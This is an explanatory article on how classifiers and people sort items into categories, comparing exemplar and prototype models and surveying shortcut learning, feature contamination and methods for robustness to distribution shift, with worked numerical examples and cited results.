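With equal weights, the similarities add up to 0.835 for the birds and 0.553 for the mammals. P(bird) is 0.835 / 1.388 = 0.60, so the model classifies the bat as a bird. With the unequal weights, the sums are 0.370 and 1.024, and P(bird) falls to 0.27, so the model correctly classifies the bat as a mammal.

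With equal weights, the bat is misclassified as a bird whatever the value of c. If u = exp(−c), the summed similarities are 2u + 2u³ for the birds and u + u² + u³ for the mammals, so the birds lead by u(1 − u + u²), which is positive for every possible u. The larger number of stored birds explains only part of the error, since averaging the similarities instead of summing them still gives P(bird) = 0.53. The unequal weights correct the error whether the classifier stores examples or averages. With them, the prototype classifier also gets the bat right, placing it 1.5 from the mammal average and 2.5 from the bird average.

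### Where the weights come from

A designer could have justified favouring egg-laying without seeing the bat, because egg-laying by itself correctly classifies six of the seven training animals as birds or mammals, while flying classifies five and body weight four. Another task would need different feature weights. If the task were to identify which animals can get into a loft through a gap under the roof, flying and size would matter but egg-laying would not, and the bat would belong with the robin.

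Nosofsky and Johansen make the same argument about people. They hold that the similarity between two things can change, because people shift their attention between features and change how sharply they distinguish items. This lets an exemplar model explain why people sometimes judge an object more similar to one category but place it in another. It also makes the model harder to refute, since someone who fits the weights after seeing the answers can match many different results.

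A network called *ALCOVE* learns how much weight to give each feature. Giving more weight to useful features and less to useless ones moves the two categories apart and draws the members of each together. But ALCOVE can reweight only the features it has, so it cannot give extra weight to a diagonal direction, such as the difference between two measurements, unless a designer adds that difference as a feature.

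Weights that improve the classification of one atypical animal may worsen that of another. In the classifier trained without the bat, the unequal weights raise P(bird) for the platypus from 0.60 to 0.69 because they give more influence to the feature it shares with birds.

### Confident answers far from every example

Because the model's last formula is a ratio, it measures which category is closer, regardless of how close either is. Suppose a classifier uses one numerical feature and stores one bird at 0 and one mammal at 2, with c = 1. An item at −1 is 1 away from the bird and 3 away from the mammal, so P(bird) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. An item at −100 resembles neither animal, but its distances are 100 and 102, so P(bird) is still 0.88.

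Some classifiers use the squared distance, which makes this worse. The item at −1 has squared distances of 1 and 9, so P(bird) is 0.9997. For the item at −100, the difference is 102² − 100² = 404, so P(bird) is almost exactly 1 for an input unlike anything the classifier has stored.

Nosofsky assumes that people use the ratio to classify an item, but judge whether they have seen it before by its total similarity to everything stored. If an item is far from all stored examples but still much closer to one category than to the others, the model predicts that people will classify it accurately and have a strong sense that it is new. A classifier can likewise report total similarity with its answer, and a designer can treat a low value as a warning.

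Nosofsky tested this assumption on data from an experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, in which people learned to assign descriptions of club members to one of two clubs by age, education and marital status. People classified the prototypes most confidently, although they had never seen them, but they were most confident of having seen the descriptions that appeared often in training. Nosofsky's model stored no abstract summary of the cases, yet with one adjustable number it ranked the descriptions almost as people had, with rank correlations of .95 for classification and .94 for recognition. Other psychologists had concluded that people store such a summary as well as individual cases.

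He treats typicality as an item's summed similarity to one category, regardless of its similarity to others. A typical item can therefore be hard to classify if it also resembles the other category. In one condition of an experiment by Bourne, figures with exactly one of two critical features always belonged to a category, while figures with both belonged to it 75% of the time. People in that condition picked the figures with both features as the better example 71% of the time, but classified them as members only 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for figures with only one. So a classifier's low confidence does not directly measure how atypical an item is.

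Computed typicality also depends on which examples were collected. For the four birds in the table, equal weights and c = 1 give the robin and the penguin the same summed similarity to birds, 2.27, because half the birds are flightless. With nine small flying birds and one penguin, the sums would be 9.1 for a robin and 2.2 for the penguin, which is much closer to human typicality ratings.

### Prototypes and exemplars in human learning

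Exemplar models can explain an early finding that seemed to show that people store prototypes. In a 1968 study that Goldstone and colleagues describe, Posner and Keele made patterns of nine dots by randomly shifting the dots of a prototype, and trained people on the shifted versions only. The learners later classified the unseen prototypes better than new distortions of them. An exemplar model predicts this because the prototype is on average closer to the training patterns than a new distortion is. It also correctly predicts that people do better on distortions they have seen than on new ones equally far from the prototype, a difference that a model storing only the prototype does not predict.

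Medin and Schaffer's 1978 categories separate the prototype and exemplar accounts more sharply. Every item has four yes/no features. Category A contains 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contains 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The items 1110 and 1010 differ only in the second feature, on which 1110 has the value that most members of A have. A prototype model therefore cannot predict that 1010 is easier to learn, however it weights the features. An exemplar model can, because it gives close neighbours more influence. Item 1010 is one feature away from two other members of A and at least two away from every member of B, while 1110 is one feature away from one other member of A and two members of B. With equal weights and c = 1, the generalized context model assigns 1110 to A with probability 0.69 and 1010 with probability 0.80. Medin and Schaffer found that people learned 1010 more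 easily.

The result was influential, partly because so many researchers reused the same nine items. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda objected that these items may have led people to memorise them. In *Prototypes in the Mist* (1998), they argue that rote learning is the obvious strategy when a few items recur and the categories barely differ. They also thought experimenters had missed the start of learning, because they usually compared the models only after long training.

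Their first two experiments used 14 pronounceable six-letter nonsense words, seven in each category. On average, two words shared 3.88 features if they came from the same category and 2.12 if they did not. The ratio of these numbers is 1.83, compared with about 1.3 typically in earlier studies. For half of the 32 students in each experiment, each category included an outlier that shared five of its six letters with the prototype of the other category. No weighted sum of the letters could classify all these words correctly.

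Smith and Minda fitted both models to each student's answers in blocks of 56 trials. They measured error by the squared differences between predicted and observed response rates, added up over the 14 words. In the first experiment, the prototype model fitted better early on, by 0.065 on average. Nosofsky had earlier summarised 13 studies in which the exemplar model led by 0.059. In the second, longer experiment, the results for the categories with outliers were as follows:

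| Trials | Error of prototype model | Error of exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Last 168 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The late reversal would be expected if students eventually memorised the outliers, which a prototype model has to misclassify. But memorisation of outliers cannot fully explain it, because the exemplar model also fitted better at the end when there were no outliers, with an error of 0.20 against 0.43 for the prototype model. In this longer experiment, the prototype model had no significant early lead in the condition without outliers.

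The comparison tests particular equations as well as ideas about memory. Smith and Minda's prototype model adds up the weights of matching features, while their exemplar model uses exponential similarity, so a difference in fit may come from the formulas rather than from what people store. Smith and Minda tried other distance and similarity formulas in the exemplar model, but it still fit worse early in learning. They also fitted the models to each student's answers separately, because their earlier study had found that averaging answers across people first puts the prototype model at a disadvantage. Nosofsky's reanalyses used averaged data, and he advises caution for that reason.

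In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 data sets based on the 1978 items and concluded that results from this structure may generalise only narrowly. This weakens the claim that people always rely on exemplars, but it does not support the claim that they store only prototypes, since the exemplar model also fit the data better late in learning with Smith and Minda's own larger and better separated categories.

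Goldstone and colleagues conclude that people use several strategies and that the categories an experimenter chooses largely determine which one they use. Evidence for exemplars is particularly strong when a category has exceptions that people must memorise individually. Some models combine simple rules with a memory for exceptions, and people seem more likely to store details of an exceptional item than of one that fits a simple description. Remembered cases can also mislead. In one study, doctors diagnosed skin disorders more easily when a case resembled an earlier one, even if the shared features were ones they knew to be irrelevant.

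Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks. Medin (2010), in *Comments on models and categorization theories*, lists the limitations of the field around 1980, when studies mostly gave university students two categories of fairly meaningless figures for less than an hour. The models used fixed features and could change only each feature's weight. He found some progress on several of these points, but wrote that research on how people learn new features remained "inconvenient for modellers".

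### Nearest neighbours and class averages

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier is the simplest machine version of an exemplar model. It stores the training data, finds the k examples closest to a new item and takes a majority vote. With equal weights, the bat's three nearest neighbours are the robin, the sparrow and the mouse, so k = 3 gives "bird" by two votes to one. With the unequal weights, the mouse and the dog are closest and outvote whichever bird comes third. With k = 7, every training animal votes, so the answer is "bird" for any input.

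The choice of k affects how atypical members are classified. Suppose a data set contains three photographs of penguins, and everything else that looks like them is a mammal. The penguins can form a majority of a new penguin's neighbours only if k is at most 5. A smaller k helps such small groups, but it also gives mislabelled examples more influence. With k = 1, any new bird whose nearest neighbour is a robin mislabelled as a mammal will also be classified as a mammal, whereas with k = 3, two correctly labelled robins nearby would outvote the mislabelled one. Adding a bat to the training data would help a nearest-neighbour classifier immediately, because the next bat would be at distance 0 from the stored one.

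The nearest-class-mean classifier is a prototype model under another name. It stores one average per category, which makes it fast and fairly insensitive to a single wrong label. It usually measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. For two categories with averages a and b, an item x is closer to a when

2(a − b) · x > |a|² − |b|²

where the dot means multiplying matching features and adding the results. This is a weighted score with a threshold, like the one in the previous section. For the seven training animals, it gives 1 point for flying, 1.33 for laying eggs and 0.33 for weighing under 500 g, with a threshold of 1.28. The bat scores 1.33 and becomes a bird. The tie under city-block distance has turned into a narrow error because of the way this method measures distance.

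A nearest-class-mean classifier has a straight line as its boundary, or a flat surface when there are more than two features, so it cannot solve XOR or learn outliers like those of Smith and Minda. A nearest-neighbour classifier can do both, but it must keep all its examples and search through them.

### Distances in a learned representation

Both methods work on any list of numbers, including the embedding that a network computes from a photograph. Psychologists often place items in a space by collecting similarity judgements for every pair and then looking for coordinates that reproduce them. As Goldstone and colleagues note, exemplar models do not explain how a person or a computer program would arrive at those coordinates on its own. A trained network solves this problem by computing coordinates for a new image without anyone having to rate it.

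A prototypical network, a method that Jake Snell and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the representation specifically for this use. In each training step, the program picks some categories and a few labelled examples of each. The network turns the examples into embeddings, and the program averages them to get a prototype for each category. It then classifies other items from the same categories with

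P(A | x) = exp(−|f(x) − p_A|²) / Σ_B exp(−|f(x) − p_B|²)

where f(x) is the embedding of x, p_A is the prototype of category A, and B runs over all the categories in that step. Training adjusts the network to make the correct category more probable. To add a new category later, a designer only needs to average the embeddings of a few examples. The network itself does not have to change.

Training the network can stretch useful directions, as the weights did for the bat, and can also create directions that no fixed feature recorded, including the diagonal ones that ALCOVE cannot use. A straight boundary between two prototypes in the embedding can correspond to a very complicated boundary between photographs. A penguin and a platypus no longer have to occupy the same point, because their photographs differ.

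But the method still represents each category by one average, its prototype. If the embedding puts flying birds in one region and flightless birds in another, the bird prototype may lie in the gap between them, closer to some mammals than to a penguin. Training discourages this for the birds it uses, but a new kind of bird can be embedded far from the prototype. With few examples, the prototype also depends heavily on which ones the designer picked, since one penguin among five birds contributes a fifth of the average.

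A learned distance is also harder to check. The table shows that the bat differs from the robin only in laying eggs, but a distance of 0.8 between two embeddings doesn't show which features differ. Two photographs may have close embeddings because the animals are alike or because both were taken in snow. The confidence formula is again a ratio, now with squared distances, so a prototypical network can assign nearly full confidence to a class even when the input is far from every prototype.

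### Typicality in language and image models

A representation may put items in the right categories without arranging them by typicality as people do. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this on more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from the studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They grouped the items by how close their embeddings were and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached about 0.55 at their best internal layers.

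The models agreed with people much less about typicality. The researchers ranked the items in each category by the angle between each item's embedding and that of the category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compared this ranking with human ratings. A score of 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and 1 means they are in the same order. BERT, an older model that builds representations of whole passages, scored 0.38, while most models that generate text one word at a time scored below 0.15. The layers that separated the categories best were systematically worse at typicality.

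This result shows that a representation can capture categories and typicality to different degrees, but it is weaker evidence about what the models have learned. The test measures the similarity between words such as "robin" and "bird", not the distance to an average bird or the summed similarity to many birds, so it covers neither the prototype model nor the exemplar model. The researchers also needed access to the embeddings, which excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. Rosch's earlier data, one of their sources, include "bat" as an atypical bird, so a zoologically correct model can differ from the typicality ratings.

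Asking a model for ratings may give a different result from measuring its embeddings. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with human ratings at .60 to .64. An earlier study of other language models found correlations between .24 and .41. The studies differ in models, materials and method, so they do not show which difference led to the higher correlations.

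Pedrotti and colleagues looked at narrower categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. For each category, they took the example that came to mind most readily and the one that came to mind least readily. They put each into a sentence, such as "a glass tumbler is a type of glass" or "a shot glass is a type of glass", and checked which sentence a model assigned a higher probability. The best of eight models, Llama-3.1-70B, favored the readier example in 73% of the categories with up to five examples, but in only 61% of those with more than ten, where guessing would give 50% in both cases.

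The models did better when people's preference was clearer. The eight models' average accuracy was about 47% for pairs whose members came to mind almost equally readily and 61% for pairs whose members differed most. These groups had only 57 and 75 pairs, so the figure for any single model is rough. The test also measures typicality only indirectly, since a sentence can be less surprising because its words are common, and people may think of an example early because they see it often.

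Other researchers have applied similarity models to image networks. In 2020, for example, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths combined deep networks with cognitive models to predict how people categorise natural photographs. Pedrotti and colleagues describe these studies as comparing human typicality judgements with the similarity between pictures of an item and pictures of its category. Vemuri and colleagues compared models across 27 categories in 2024 and found that language models matched human typicality judgements better than image models did. Pedrotti and colleagues tested two models trained on both images and text, and these did no better than the text-only models at picking the example that comes to mind more readily. One possible reason is that typicality depends partly on facts a photograph rarely shows, such as whether a bird sings or migrates.

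## Learning the features from data

A classifier that starts from the pixels of a photograph is not bound by the accuracy limit of three yes/no features, but it learns which patterns matter only from the training data. If most of the birds in those data appear against the sky, the classifier learns to treat blue pixels as evidence for "bird", although a zoologist would not list them as a feature of birds.

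### Fitting features and weights together

A typical image classifier has two parts. The larger part turns the pixels into an embedding, f₁(x) to fₙ(x). The last layer uses it to give each category a weighted score, like the points for the eight animals, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts both parts at once:

1. The program gives every weight in the network a random starting value.
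2. It runs a batch of labelled photographs through the network and computes the loss, usually the average of −log P(correct label). The loss is close to 0 when the correct labels get probabilities close to 1.
3. For each weight, it calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then returns to step 2 with another batch.

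The features and the last layer's weights influence each other during training. Changing the feature fₖ changes a score in proportion to the last layer's weight on fₖ, and changing that weight changes the score in proportion to the value of fₖ. Training therefore tends to refine the features that the last layer already weights heavily.

Zhang and Bottou (2023) recall in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that researchers in the 1960s often thought it hopeless to learn features from examples. Some used random features and others designed features by hand, until Rumelhart and colleagues showed in 1986 that useful features can arise as a side effect of reducing errors. But training keeps a feature if it lowers the loss on the training data, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the category.

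### Shape and background

Suppose a network can learn two yes/no features, shape and background, for telling birds from mammals. In the training data, shape agrees with the label in 90% of cases and background in 95%. The two categories are equally common, and the features' errors are independent. The network is then used in a new place, where background agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

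After the shift, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only background falls from 95% to 10%, while that of one that uses only shape stays at 90%. A classifier that uses both is no more accurate than one that uses only background. The weights that give the most accurate probabilities are log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for background and log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape, so background decides every case in which the two disagree. Shape affects only the confidence, which is 99.4% when the features agree and 68% when they don't. After the shift, half of the answers given with 99.4% confidence are wrong.

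If a second shape feature, the outline of the beak, also agrees with the label in 90% of cases, with independent errors, the two shape features have a combined weight of 4.39 and can outweigh the background.

| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 10% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |
| Background and shape | 95% | 10% |
| Background, shape and beak | 98.1% | 82.8% |

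A designer can prevent this error by fixing a feature set that leaves out background, but accuracy then falls by five percentage points wherever background remains reliable. The background classifier is still more accurate overall than the shape classifier if fewer than about 6% of inputs come from the new place.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails under different conditions. It distinguishes shortcuts from overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but fails even on new examples from the same source.

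"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training data, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same arrangement well, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned to classify them by location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original arrangement, because the moons were smaller. A test that keeps this arrangement cannot distinguish either rule from one based on shape, since all three give the right answers.

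Shortcuts in real data are often harder to see. One network that detected pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Other networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. According to Geirhos and colleagues, much larger data sets do not remove such shortcuts, because cows usually stand on grass.

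A shortcut can also be a real property of the object. Image networks of the time relied heavily on texture, so they labeled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as "elephant". Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant, but the networks gave it too much weight relative to shape. A designer can block some shortcuts by choosing the network's structure. A convolutional network could not have used the star-and-moon shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position.

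Animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until researchers found that the rats were smelling the paint.

### The preference for simple features

Background outweighs shape in the example because it predicts the label better. Networks may also favour a feature because it is easier to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each input combined two images. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a car or a truck, and either half alone determined the label. The networks used only the digits, so replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard training methods solved the problem.

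A small model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how an unreliable feature can beat a perfect one. With labels y of +1 or −1, each input consists of two numbers, β_c·y and β_s·a. The first always has the same sign as the label. The second has the same sign with probability α. The constants β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features, such as how bright they are in an image. A linear classifier trained step by step comes to favour the unreliable feature when

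β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

If the weights start at zero, the two sides are proportional to the first training updates to the two weights. With α = 0.95, the unreliable feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the perfect one for its weight to grow faster at first.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, whose length is

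bits to describe the predictor + N × average bits to correct its predictions

where N is the number of training examples. Describing the predictor costs the same however many examples there are, so a simple predictor wins when N is small and a more accurate one when N is large. For example, suppose background agrees with the label in only 85% of cases and shape in 90%. A label then costs about 0.61 bits given background and 0.47 given shape. If a shape predictor takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice at about 7,100 examples.

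More data of the same kind would not help in the original example, where the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time. Encoding a label takes only 0.29 bits once the background is known, so the background is both simpler and more predictive. Marty and colleagues also warn that, with enough data, a network can benefit from learning complicated clues to where each picture came from, which fail in a new place. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched between features in the order it predicts.

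The strength of the preference for simple features depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns the calculated changes in loss into steps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, which favours the dominant feature, with Muon, which learns features more evenly. On digits with an added misleading pixel, gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright, so a preference for simple features is not always harmful.

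### Feature contamination

All these explanations involve features that predict the label in the training data. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that networks also learn features unrelated to the label. Their proof concerns networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's activity raises a network's score for "bird". Training pushes the neuron's weights towards the features of birds and away from those of mammals, but an example changes these weights only when the neuron is active. As the neuron comes to respond to birds, it becomes inactive for most mammals. If it is active for all birds and 10% of mammals, and background brightness averages 0.5 in both categories, the net push on its brightness weight is proportional to 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1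 = 0.45. The neuron therefore becomes sensitive to brightness even though brightness doesn't help predict the label. In a linear network, every example contributes, so the pushes from birds and mammals cancel.

This does no harm while backgrounds stay the same. Suppose the neuron gives a weight of 1 to a shape feature and to each of two background features. A bird with values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 produces an output of 2. If both background values fall to −0.6, the sum is −0.2 and the output is 0. The shape has not changed, but the neuron no longer passes on any information about it.

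Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can have almost no error on the training distribution but still have substantial error after the shift. This holds even when the useful features predict the label perfectly and don't overlap with the background features. The proof assumes only two categories, a fixed last layer and a shift that makes the background values negative, so it establishes that the mechanism is possible but not how much damage it does in ordinary networks.

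Their main experiment used CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions, and other pretrained networks that cope well with shifts. The researchers trained a new network, the student, to reproduce a pretrained network's embeddings of the training images, then fitted a linear classifier to each set of embeddings. The students did about as well as the pretrained networks on ordinary test data but much worse after a shift. Effective robustness is accuracy after a shift beyond what accuracy on ordinary test data would predict. On shifts based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the students closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between ordinary and pretrained networks. They did even worse on wildlife photographs and on images in different artistic styles.

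Any shortcuts in the teachers' embeddings should have hurt both teachers and students, so shortcuts alone do not readily explain the gap. But contamination is not necessarily the cause either, because each student matched its teacher only on the training images, and many different networks could do that while differing on other images.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added red pixels, unrelated to the labels, to images of ten kinds of object. In visualisations, the features of a network trained on these images differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original images. The students' neurons also responded to fewer categories after training, as the theory predicts. These observations show that the ingredients of contamination occur in deep networks, but they do not measure how many errors contamination causes.

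If contamination is common, removing the correlation between background and label will not be enough, because the argument never needed one.

### Broader pretraining

Pretraining means training a network on a large general data set before adapting it to a particular task. A more varied data set gives the network more features to draw on and makes a shortcut that works in one setting less useful across the data set as a whole. Zhang and colleagues call pretraining the most effective known way to improve accuracy after a shift in the data, though they add that it works partly by making the training data cover more of the cases the network meets later.

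Results from two studies on the Waterbirds data set suggest how large the benefit of pretraining can be. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and reached 74.9% with ordinary training. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained from scratch and reached 32.2%. Other differences between the studies may account for part of the gap.

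Pretraining can also replace structure that a designer would otherwise build in. In *Benefit of Structured Representations*, Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) compared a standard image network with one designed to handle quarter-turns of an image exactly. When both were trained from scratch, the network with the built-in structure was 10.3 percentage points more accurate on average across nine data sets, and its advantage was greater on the smaller sets. After both were pretrained on ImageNet, the structured network was 2.8 points less accurate than the standard one.

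Even a large pretraining run discards useful features. Zhang and Bottou point out that training need not keep a feature that adds nothing to what the others provide. In the bird example, the beak might be such a feature if the background were perfectly reliable, even though the beak would be valuable after a shift. To test this, they trained the same network ten times on ImageNet from different random starting points and joined the ten embeddings. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 75.6% to 78.4%. With a linear classifier fitted to the embeddings, accuracy on iNaturalist, a data set of plant and animal species, rose from 37.9% to 49.7%. A single network with more weights than the ten together reached only 38.7%.

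What a network learns in pretraining depends on the task as well as the amount of data. *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) analyses pretraining as learning the association between an input and something paired with it, such as a photograph and its caption. If the captions never mention birds' beaks, training on them does little to make the network represent beaks.

### Reweighting groups

A designer who knows the shortcut can make it useless by changing how much each training example counts. In the bird example, 950 of 1,000 photographs have a background that agrees with the label and 50 do not. If each of the 50 counts 19 times as much, background agrees with the label in half of the weighted data and no longer predicts the label, while shape still agrees with the label in 90% of it.

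Group DRO, a method by Sagawa and colleagues, gives more weight during training to the group with the highest loss. In the results Kirichenko and colleagues collected, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 93.5%, because the classifier could no longer benefit from the usual match between birds and backgrounds.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network, finding the examples it gets wrong and giving them more weight in a second round of training. It reached 86.7% on Waterbirds using a pretrained network and settings chosen on a validation set with group labels. When Li and colleagues tested the method without pretraining or group labels, it reached only 32.9%, almost no better than ordinary training.

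Zhai writes that reweighting usually does not work as expected. One difficulty is that a large network can memorise the 50 unusual photographs. Once their loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 makes little difference. The good results on Waterbirds therefore depend on other factors besides the weights, such as careful tuning on data with known groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier that relies on background may have learned shape but given it too little weight, or it may never have learned shape. Kirichenko and colleagues devised a simple method to find out which. They keep the trained network's features fixed and replace its last layer with one fitted to a small data set in which all groups are equally common. If accuracy on the worst group rises sharply, the network had already learned the useful features.

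The method worked about as well as Group DRO on four data sets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut because only 1% of the photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are the shortcut. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead the classifier. All the networks were pretrained, and the figures are worst-group accuracies.

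| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Another test suggests that the networks had learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey.

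A network does not always learn the features that a new last layer would need. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits and vehicles, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle well if the digit matched the label in every training image, but it could if the digit matched in 99% or 95% of them. These networks had no pretraining, so a few counterexamples in the training data can be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, even if its answers barely use it.

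Retraining only the last layer also had a limited effect on texture bias. A standard ImageNet network followed shape over texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Fitting a new last layer to images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve results for the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. Feature contamination may be one reason, because if a single learned feature mixes the bird with its background, no weight on that feature can separate them.

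### Fine-tuning without distorting features

Fine-tuning continues the training of all the weights in a pretrained network on data for a new task. It usually improves ordinary accuracy, but it can damage features that would have been useful after a shift in the data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning with training only the last layer on ten data sets. Fine-tuning had higher average ordinary accuracy (85% versus 83%) but lower average accuracy after a shift (59% versus 66%).

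Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has produced the perfect feature, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂. A new last layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in all the training data for the new task.

If only v can change, it rises to 1 and the output is correct everywhere. In fine-tuning, the weight on x₁ changes too. With very small steps, v ends at 0.79 and the weight on x₁ at 1.27, which multiply to 1 and fit the training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ stays at 1, because x₂ was always 0 in training, which made the gradient for that weight 0. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the output is therefore 0.79 instead of 1.

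In the example, if v is already 1 when fine-tuning begins, there is no error to correct, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on ordinary data and 10 on shifted data, and the features changed 10 to 100 times less.

Ordinary fine-tuning can still be more accurate after a shift than training only the last layer if the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that methods designed to preserve a pretrained network's weights, features or outputs do not improve accuracy after a shift for every type of network.

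### Generative classifiers

Most classifiers estimate P(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. They can stop learning once a few features, such as the background of a picture, predict the labels well. A generative classifier instead learns p(x | y), a model of what the inputs in each category look like, and picks the category that maximises p(x | y) · P(y). Because it has to model the whole picture, it also has to learn features other than the background.

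Li and colleagues built such classifiers from two kinds of generative model. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a photograph, removes it once given the label "bird" and once given "mammal", and chooses the label that produces the smaller error. For text, they used a language model that is given the label first and then predicts each word of the comment.

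They tested the method on five standard data sets, training every model from scratch and choosing settings without information about the shift. The data sets were Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon, with tissue samples from a new hospital, and FMoW, with satellite images from later years and different regions. The figures after a shift are accuracy on the new hospital for Camelyon and worst-group accuracy for the other four. "Best other" is the best result after a shift among ordinary training and three methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts.

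| Data set | Ordinary data: standard training | Ordinary data: generative | After a shift: standard training | After a shift: best other | After a shift: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
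| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the highest accuracy after a shift on all five data sets, but the margins varied widely. On CelebA, they led the best alternative by only half a percentage point. On CivilComments, the gain came with a loss of almost 11 points on ordinary data. Their 79.4% on Waterbirds is well below the 92.9% from retraining the last layer of a pretrained network, although that method also had group labels.

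To find out why the method works, Li and colleagues measured how strongly individual comments in CivilComments still changed the weights as training went on. For comments that the shortcut classified correctly, this influence soon vanished in the standard classifier but persisted in the generative one. Larger standard image networks did no better on Waterbirds, so size does not seem to explain the difference there.

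A classifier that models all the features can still rely on the wrong one. In the example with shape and background, a perfect generative classifier would learn the same weights of 2.20 and 2.94, and its accuracy would also fall to 10%. Li and colleagues found a similar limit in artificial data. Their generative classifier ignored the shortcut when the useful feature varied little within each category. When they made that feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than a standard one both before and after the shift. This limit matters for categories with many atypical members, because flightless birds, for example, make flight a less consistent sign of a bird.

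Diffusion classifiers are also slow, and may need 100 to 250 runs of the network to score one label for one image. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, replaced diffusion with a model that predicts an image piece by piece, and averaged its results over several random orders of the pieces. This was more accurate and up to 25 times faster.

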